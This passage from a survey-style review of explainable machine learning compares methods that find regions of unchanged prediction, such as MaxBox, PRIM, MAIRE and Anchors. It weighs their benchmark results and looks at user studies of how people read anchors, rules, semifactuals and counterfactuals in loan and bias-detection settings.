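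The tests covered five instances per dataset with each model, so each method explained 120 predictions. With two classes, a prediction counted as unchanged if the class stayed the same. Otherwise, it had to stay within a closeness interval that extended one standard deviation of the model's predictions to either side of the instance's own prediction. This interval is generous, because if the predictions follow a bell curve, the interval around an average prediction contains about two thirds of them.

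MaxBox, PRIM, the adapted MAIRE and Anchors all had a target precision of 1. The table shows results for searches that used the training data. Maximality was measured either on those data or on 1,000 fresh inputs from the outer box. "Corrected" refers to the step that adjusts the edges with new queries.

| Method | Maximal on training data | Maximal on fresh inputs | Maximal on fresh inputs, corrected | Queries | Queries, corrected |
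|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxBox | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 184 | 55,769 |
| PRIM | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 184 | 46,070 |
| MAIRE | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 184 | 68,126 |
| Anchors | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 26,402 | 94,448 |

Before correction, MaxBox had the highest precision on both the training data and the fresh inputs. PRIM's boxes had the largest coverage on average but included more fresh inputs with a different prediction. PRIM also gave different boxes on different runs because it breaks ties at random.

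MaxBox's maximality fell from 0.60 to 0.06 when Dandl and colleagues switched to fresh inputs. The search had only 184 training points per prediction on average, so a box's edge could stop well short of the true boundary with no training point to reveal the gap. PRIM's higher score of 0.18 isn't clearly an advantage, because if the benchmark applied the formula literally, some of its boxes may have passed because they were impure.

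The differences in precision are also less certain than the ranking suggests. Dandl and colleagues compared the methods in pairs, with a significance threshold of about 0.0014 to allow for 36 comparisons. On fresh inputs, MaxBox's precision differed significantly from that of Anchors but not from that of PRIM (p = 0.025) or MAIRE (p = 0.62). But PRIM's coverage of fresh inputs differed significantly from that of every other method. The tests treated the two methods' results in each pair as independent, although both methods had explained the same 120 predictions. A paired test might have detected more differences.

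### What the extra queries bought

The correction step brought all four methods to nearly the same maximality on fresh inputs, between 0.39 and 0.41. About six boxes in ten still had room to grow, partly because the step stops once it can't add a slice that spans 5% of a feature's range.

When PRIM used the training data, the correction raised its precision on fresh inputs but seems to have lowered its coverage, since the p-values for higher coverage were 1. Lower coverage would be expected because PRIM's boxes had been too large and the correction cut off the impure parts. Dandl and colleagues write that the correction increased coverage and precision for all methods, but their own tests don't support this for PRIM's coverage here.

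Starting with a better sample can reduce the number of queries needed for correction. When MaxBox used fresh inputs from the outer box instead of the training data, the search took 1,621 queries rather than 184, but the total after correction fell from 55,769 to 37,627. Maximality after correction also rose slightly, to 0.43. PRIM's total also fell, but MAIRE's rose from 68,126 to 92,976.

### Anchors at an unusual setting

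Dandl and colleagues report that all three box methods had higher coverage and precision than Anchors and used fewer queries. But they ran Anchors with a precision threshold of 1 instead of its usual 0.95, and split every numeric feature into 20 bins.

Both choices make its rules narrower. With 20 equal bins in the loan model, the applicant's rule would cover 0.25% of inputs, a hundredth of the largest homogeneous box's coverage. At a threshold of 0.95, an anchor could also have left out some conditions. No rule could pass the published acceptance test at a threshold of 1, because the lower confidence bound never reaches 1 after a finite number of samples. The software presumably used a looser test, like the one in Seldon's code.

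Dandl and colleagues chose this setting because they wanted homogeneous boxes and had to hold every method to the same standard. The result shows that Anchors is poor at finding such boxes, but it doesn't show that Anchors is poor at its own task. The claim about coverage is also weaker than it sounds, because none of the three methods differed significantly from Anchors on the training data.

### A simulated reader

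Ribeiro and colleagues tested how well a reader could predict the model's answers for new cases after seeing one explanation. They ran Anchors at its usual threshold of 0.95 and simulated a reader who makes a prediction only if the anchor's rule applies. They compared this with LIME, which fits a linear surrogate near the instance. LIME doesn't specify where its surrogate applies, so they simulated two kinds of reader for it. A naive reader uses the surrogate for every new case, while a careful one uses it only when the probability it gives is above some cutoff.

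The tests covered three types of model on three datasets, which were about income, rearrest after prison (recidivism) and Lending Club loans. All figures are percentages of held-out cases.

| Dataset | Model | Precision, Anchors | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, Anchors | Coverage, careful LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | logistic | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income | boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
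| Income | neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism | logistic | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Recidivism | boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Recidivism | neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans | logistic | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans | boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans | neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The precision columns alone exaggerate the advantage of Anchors, because the naive reader makes a prediction for every case, while the anchor reader makes one for fewer than a third. The careful reader gives a better comparison, because Ribeiro and colleagues set each cutoff so that this reader's average precision matched that of Anchors. At equal average precision, LIME covered more cases in five of the nine combinations, including all three income models, and Anchors covered more for all three loan models.

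Ribeiro and colleagues found those cutoffs, which ranged from 67% to 91%, by looking at the test cases, and they point out that a real reader could not have done this. The result therefore shows that a linear surrogate can contain as much usable information as a rule, but the reader doesn't know when to rely on it.

A user also learns little from a single anchor. For the neural network on the recidivism data, an average anchor applied to only about one new case in ninety. A well-chosen set covers more cases. For the boosted trees on the same data, ten selected anchors covered about half of the test cases. Ten average anchors could have covered at most 48%, even with no overlap, so the selected ones must have covered more cases on average.

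Neither precision nor coverage measures conflicts between anchors, which Siala and colleagues found for every dataset and model when they repeated the 2018 set-up.

### MAIRE's combined rules

Sharma and colleagues also compared sets of rules. They trained a neural network on each of the Adult, Abalone and German credit datasets and explained a random sample of training instances. They then combined these explanations into a set by repeatedly adding the rule that increased total coverage most. If several rules apply to a new case, the set predicts the class most of them give.

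With a precision threshold of 0.95, MAIRE's sets of explanations covered more held-out cases than those from Anchors or LIME, and did so with fewer explanations. Their precision also fell least as the sets grew. Sharma and colleagues plot these results as averages over five trials.

The comparison is fairer than the regional-descriptor benchmark in one respect, because all three methods used the same binned data and the same threshold. But MAIRE's advantage may not come from gradient ascent, because each method had its own procedure for choosing which explanations to combine, and MAIRE can let a condition span several neighbouring bins, which a standard anchor can't. Testing a version of Anchors that could merge bins would show how much of the difference remains.

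Sharma and colleagues also ran MAIRE on the original, unbinned data. Coverage was about the same on Adult and Abalone but clearly lower on German credit, an anomaly they leave for further investigation. Any box with its edges on the bin cuts is also available without bins, so a perfect search for single boxes would not lose coverage on its own sample. The search may have missed good boxes on German credit, which has the most features of the three datasets, or the wider choice of edges may have produced rules that combined less well.

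### Rules read from the trees themselves

If the model consists of decision trees, a method with access to its internals can use the trees' conditions. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, collect the paths through all the trees and treat each as a candidate rule. They use answer set programming, in which the user specifies constraints and preferences and a solver finds the best selection of rules. To explain one prediction, the solver considers only rules that apply to the instance.

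They compared this method with Anchors and with PyXAI, a library that uses logic solvers to find conditions that guarantee the prediction. They tested the methods on single decision trees, random forests and LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, which PyXAI didn't support. They explained 100 instances in each of five splits of 14 datasets. Anchors ran out of memory on the largest dataset, so the table gives averages over the other 13.

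| Model | Method | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Anchors | 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Decision tree | path rule | 3.9 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Decision tree | PyXAI | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0.40 | under 0.01 |
| Random forest | Anchors | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 17.7 |
| Random forest | path rule | 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Random forest | PyXAI | 35.2 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.0 |
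| LightGBM | Anchors | 43.9 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 10.7 |
| LightGBM | path rule | 2.6 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

For single trees, the rules with a proof covered more held-out cases than Anchors did. For random forests, the same approach produced rules that averaged 35 conditions and covered a third as many cases as Anchors. The rules were this long partly because Takemura and Inoue turned off the step that merges several conditions on one feature. Merging would not raise the coverage, however, and Anchors covered more cases because it allows rare exceptions.

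The path rules are fast, but for a forest their precision is only 0.81, because each rule comes from a single tree that the other trees can outvote. Takemura and Inoue set no minimum precision for these rules, so their coverage isn't comparable with that of rules that had to reach a precision of 0.95.

A dataset of autism screenings gives the clearest test of accuracy, because the decision tree uses only one condition there. Both methods that read the tree found that condition, which covered 62% of cases on average. Anchors' rules averaged 1.55 conditions and covered 11%. Binning is the likely cause, because a rule confined to one narrow bin can't express "any score below the cutoff".

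### One method on one dataset

The results for Anchors on Adult differ greatly between two of these studies, which shows that comparing numbers across papers is risky.

| Study | Model | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | logistic | 96% | 11% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | boosted trees | 96% | 10% |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | neural network | 96% | 8% |
| Takemura and Inoue | decision tree | 98% | 26% |
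| Takemura and Inoue | random forest | 99% | 36% |
| Takemura and Inoue | boosted trees | 100% | 1% |

Both studies used a threshold of 0.95 and measured coverage on held-out cases. But Ribeiro and colleagues balanced the data so that high and low earners were equally common, whereas about three quarters of people in the original data are low earners. A short rule can cover many people when a model predicts low income for most of them, which may explain the higher figures for the decision tree and the random forest.

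The 1% coverage for boosted trees is harder to explain. Those anchors had 94 conditions on average, although Adult has only 14 features. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision guarantee forced the search to choose more specific anchors. But the boosted trees in the 2018 study had short anchors with ten times the coverage. The cause seems more likely to be a difference in how the two experiments encoded the data than the complexity of the model.

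Even comparisons within a study often change more than the method:

| Study | Required precision | Numeric features | Precision and coverage measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dandl and colleagues | 1 for all methods | 20 bins for Anchors, none for the others | training data and uniform samples |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | 0.95 for Anchors, matched for careful LIME | binned | held-out cases |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.95 | the same bins for all methods | held-out cases |
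| Takemura and Inoue | 0.95 for Anchors, none for path rules, proof for PyXAI | bins for Anchors, the trees' own cuts for the others | held-out cases |

The cleanest comparison is among MaxBox, PRIM and MAIRE in the regional-descriptor benchmark, because all three used the same threshold, sample and outer box, and none used bins. The volumes that Havasi and colleagues report for their guarantee regions can't be added to that ranking, because the researchers allowed a precision of 99% and didn't run any of these three methods.

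### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly compare a new method with Anchors and leave out the other box searches, as the 2026 tests of MAnchors and CovAXp did.

*MiSS* compares its method with a wider range of others, including LORE, but its tabular test used only logistic regression, one of the easiest models to explain. Its main experiments use three-dimensional shapes stored as clouds of points. An explanation is a set of regions of the shape that keeps the prediction the same when patches from other shapes replace the rest. In most settings, these explanations had higher precision and coverage than those from other rule-based methods. The scores depend on the replacement patches, so they are weak evidence of how well boxes work on tabular data.

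Research on feature attribution offers a more useful model for future tests. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated random logical formulas with three to ten variables and trained neural networks to compute them without error. Because they knew each formula, they could calculate each variable's responsibility for the output and compare it with each attribution method's scores. For the largest formulas that could include "not" and "exclusive or", the average distance from the correct answer was 0.07 for their own method and 0.27 for Shapley values, where 0 is a perfect match.

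They did not test any method that returns regions, but the same networks would be suitable for testing one. Each network has twelve yes-or-no inputs, some of which the formula ignores. A rule either fixes an input to the instance's value or leaves it free, so each instance has only 4,096 possible rules. A researcher could check them all, find the widest rule without exceptions, and measure how much of that rule's coverage each search had missed.

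## Do these regions help people understand a prediction?

A wide and precise region is of little use if people misread it. Researchers usually test people's understanding by showing them some explanations and asking them to predict what the model will do with other inputs. Most of the relevant studies used anchors or other rules, and none showed participants a box of unchanged predictions.

### Twenty-six students

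Besides their test with simulated readers, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student looked at ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's answers for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Students who saw anchors for the Adult data saw LIME's feature weights for the recidivism data, and vice versa.

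The researchers asked the students to answer only when they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, "correct" is the share of answered cases that a student got right, and times are in seconds per prediction.

| Explanations seen | Adult, correct | Adult, answered | Adult, time | Recidivism, correct | Recidivism, answered | Recidivism, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
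| none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| one from LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
| one anchor | 100% | 43.1% | 13.0 | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| two from LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

On Adult, one anchor eliminated students' wrong answers, which made up 36% of cases with no explanation and 28% with one LIME explanation. But students with the anchor left more than half of the cases unanswered. They got about 43% of all cases right, about the same as with no explanation (44%) and fewer than with LIME (61%). These three figures are the percentage of cases answered multiplied by the percentage of those answers that were correct.

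That advantage disappeared after the second explanation. Both groups were then wrong in about 8% of cases, but LIME's readers were right in 71% and the anchors' readers in 54%. On the recidivism data, the anchors' readers did better after two explanations. Both groups gave correct answers about equally often, but LIME's readers were wrong in 17% of cases and the anchors' readers in 2%.

The students also predicted how a model would answer questions about two pictures. With anchors, 93% of their predictions were correct for the first picture and 99% for the second, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME. For the first picture, students who saw LIME explanations did worse than students with no explanation (62%).

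These figures come from very few people. The "answered" percentages are consistent with 13 students per method, each predicting ten cases, so the perfect score on Adult is based on about 56 answers. If the true precision were 95%, all 56 would be correct about 6% of the time. The drop from 98% to 73% when students using LIME saw a second explanation also suggests that the results depended heavily on which explanations and cases the students happened to get.

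It's also unclear how the students used the anchors. In the simulated test, an average anchor applied to about a tenth of new Adult cases, yet students answered 43% of cases after seeing one anchor. Either the anchors in the study were unusually broad, or students also answered cases that their anchor didn't cover.

The speed results are more consistent. Anchors were faster to use than LIME in all six comparisons, often taking about half the time or less. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

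### When "I don't know" isn't allowed

When people can skip cases, explanations that apply to only a few cases have an advantage. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore made participants answer every case. They also made sure the model was wrong in half of the cases, so nobody could succeed by guessing the true label instead of the model's prediction. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

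In one test, participants predicted the model's output for new inputs before and after seeing explanations of 16 examples. In the other, they predicted what the model would do with an altered version of an input whose explanation they could see. On the Adult data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 70.7%. Anchors raised it by 5.0 points, which could be chance (p = 0.23). On film reviews, neither method raised accuracy by more than two points.

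These results don't show that LIME is better than Anchors. The 95% interval for the gain from Anchors runs from −3.6 to 13.6 points, which overlaps most of LIME's interval, and each combination of method and dataset had only about four participants. Participants also had to answer every question, which put Anchors at a disadvantage. If a rule applies to a tenth of new cases, the participant has to guess the rest, so even perfect use of that rule would raise accuracy by only about three points.

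*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the comparison with a trained algorithm in place of the human participants. After 16 training examples, the algorithm's accuracy was 94% with LIME, 89% with Anchors and 82% with no explanation, the same order as for people on the Adult data. But the algorithm received an explanation of the same case it had to predict, which may have revealed part of the answer. To avoid this, Hase and Bansal's test on new inputs kept the explained cases separate from the cases to be predicted.

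One example shows how people can misapply an anchor. The model rated a film review positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". An altered version replaced that word with "teary" and changed other words too, and the model rated it negative. The anchor covers only texts that contain "bittersweet", so it can't be used to predict the rating of the altered review. Someone who thought the word was *necessary* for a positive rating would have correctly predicted a negative one, but for a bad reason.

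Sharma and colleagues tested MAIRE by giving 25 people up to ten keywords from a document and asking them to guess its label. They too penalised "don't know" answers, counting "can not infer" as wrong. The table shows how often the guesses matched the model's prediction.

| Documents | LIME | SHAP | Anchors | L2X | MAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews, two labels | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
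| newsgroup posts, four labels | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

SHAP and L2X rank features. With only ten documents of each kind, MAIRE's lead over Anchors on the newsgroup posts is half a document per person. The test also provides little evidence about boxes, because the participants saw words without ranges. Someone who sees a list of medical terms can guess "medicine" without understanding anything about the model.

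### Rules or weights?

A much larger study suggests that the better format depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the outputs of two neural networks, one for wine quality and one for whether mushrooms were edible. Participants saw feature weights, a decision tree or both. Weights helped most with the wine data, where the features had roughly linear effects, and the tree's rules helped most with the less linear mushroom data.

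People were less accurate when the tree was no longer on screen and they had to recall its rules. This may also have limited the gain from anchors in Hase and Bansal's test on new inputs, where participants couldn't look back at the explanations. In both formats, finding a change that would alter the prediction was harder than predicting the output.

The trees in this study described the whole model, whereas a box describes the region around one input. Rawshan and colleagues chose whole-model trees because people tend to apply the same rules to every case. If that is right, some readers will apply one customer's box to customers outside it.

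### Do people make better decisions?

Predicting a model's output is different from deciding whether to trust it. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues asked 300 people to judge real outcomes, either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant had reoffended. A third got no help, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an anchor.

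On the income data, seeing the prediction improved people's accuracy, but adding the anchor made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending data, neither improved accuracy. Of the 200 people who saw predictions, only 14 were more accurate than the model, and four of those had seen anchors.

We would expect this from the definition of an anchor. The rule shows where the model gives the same prediction, but that prediction may be wrong. A reader can catch the mistake only if they know enough about the subject for the rule to look wrong.

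### Which "even if" statements do people prefer?

Aryal and Keane ran two studies for their 2026 paper, each with 15 people and 32 loan scenarios. In each scenario, participants chose which of two semifactuals would be more useful feedback for the customer.

The first study compared a bare statement, such as "Even if you asked for $65k you would be successful", with a version that added a reason, such as the customer's fair credit score. People chose the version with a reason in 69% of scenarios where the bank had approved the loan and 80% where it had refused. The second study compared bare statements that Aryal and Keane's method rated good or bad, and people chose the good ones 69% and 81% of the time. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense the unstated reason behind a good statement. But the good statements also described larger changes to the loan, so people may have preferred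 them for that reason instead.

Neither study tested whether participants understood the model better. Hase and Bansal asked their participants to rate explanations and found no evidence that higher ratings went with correct predictions. The 2026 results can therefore help in deciding how to word a semifactual, but not whether to use one. They also point to a shortcoming of boxes, which list many "even if" statements without giving a reason for any of them.

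### Justifying a refusal

A bank could use a box to justify its decision, for example by telling the 22-year-old car buyer that more savings would not have changed her rating. Dandl and colleagues note that such a statement convinces only people who already know that savings lower the risk. Without that knowledge, she can't tell whether more savings would be an improvement.

A true "even if" statement can also discourage someone who is close to approval. In the two-input loan model, suppose an applicant asks for 0.6 and has a debt of 0.6. The model refuses her because the total is above 1. The bank could truthfully say, "Even if you had asked for a quarter less, we would have refused you." But the model would have approved her if she had asked for a third less.

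Aryal and Keane cite McCloy and Byrne's finding that "even if" thoughts reduce regret, and Green's finding that they help dissuade people from taking further action. Kenny and Huang's user studies suggest that semifactuals ("even if" explanations) are more useful after a good outcome and counterfactuals after a bad one. A bank that wants to help a refused applicant should therefore start with a counterfactual.

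A counterfactual can also be a box. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, showed 252 people loan refusals together with changes that would have led to approval. Some participants saw a single approved combination of values, and others saw a range for each value. Those who saw ranges understood the system better, by their own account and in a test, and were more confident in their answers. Presenting the information as numbers, sentences or pictures affected participants' speed but not their understanding.

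This is the best evidence that ordinary people can read boxes. It applies only indirectly to a refused applicant's region of unchanged prediction, because that region shows what would *not* have helped. The result is more likely to apply to an approved applicant, whose region also gives ranges that lead to approval.

### A safety margin

An approved applicant may want to know how much her circumstances could worsen before the model would refuse her. She needs a box for this, because ranges found by changing one feature at a time don't account for several features changing at once.

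A precision of 1 matters more when a region is used as a safety margin than in most other uses. In the loan model's 95% box, all the exceptions are in the corner where both values are high, so the margin would fail after the applicant's loan request and debt had both grown, which is when she would need it.

A different problem is that the car buyer will leave her box on her next birthday, even though her age alone wouldn't change her rating. Any margin also lasts only until the bank changes its model.

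### Looking for bias

Boxes might also help people notice that a model is unfair or inaccurate. Dandl and colleagues give the example of a box of applications that a model predicts are risky, which includes loans of €300 or less to people with plenty of money in their checking accounts. These customers should be low risk, so the box would suggest a fault in the model.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, tested whether people notice bias when they see anchors. They showed 438 people seven decisions by a loan model that favoured men. Two applicants differed only in sex, and the model approved just one of them. Each participant saw one of six displays. Four gave every feature a weight, one showed how the output changes as each feature varies alone, and one showed anchors.

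| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP, waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP, force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| one feature at a time | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The two displays most like regions scored lowest on comprehension and perceived bias and highest on trust, which is a poor result when the model is biased. The comprehension score favours displays of feature weights, because two of its three questions asked which feature mattered most and which way the features pushed the decision, and an anchor shows neither. But this doesn't explain why fewer of the people shown anchors noticed the bias.

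Even people who read a box correctly can miss bias, because a box that includes both sexes doesn't show that the model is fair. Suppose the loan model approves men up to a total of 1 but women only up to 0.8, and half of all applicants are women. For a man or a woman at (0.2, 0.3), the largest homogeneous box includes both sexes and lets both amounts rise to 0.4. It covers 16% of applicants, while the best box with only men covers 12.5%. Neither applicant's box shows the bias, although the model refuses 18% of all women when it would have approved men with the same amounts.

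An auditor could find all these women by changing the recorded sex in each application and querying the model once per person. The same check is useful when a box leaves out one sex, because a search based on a small sample can exclude a category by chance.

### What an edge doesn't mean

People may treat the edge of a box as a target, but the car buyer could cross an edge by asking for €3,999 and still be rated a moderate risk. The box also doesn't show which rating lies beyond an edge, and that rating could be high risk instead of low.

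People can also misread a narrow range as a sign that a feature is important. The range may be narrow only because the search widened another feature first, used coarse bins or stopped too early. Repeating the search with a different sample would reveal some of these cases.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general form of the problem, in which people find an explanation easy to understand and read more into it than it contains. This is a particular risk with boxes because they are easy to read. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing each explanation with a second one that corrects the likely misreading. For the car buyer, the ranges for changing one feature at a time would show that turning 23 won't change her rating, and a counterfactual would show her what could change it.
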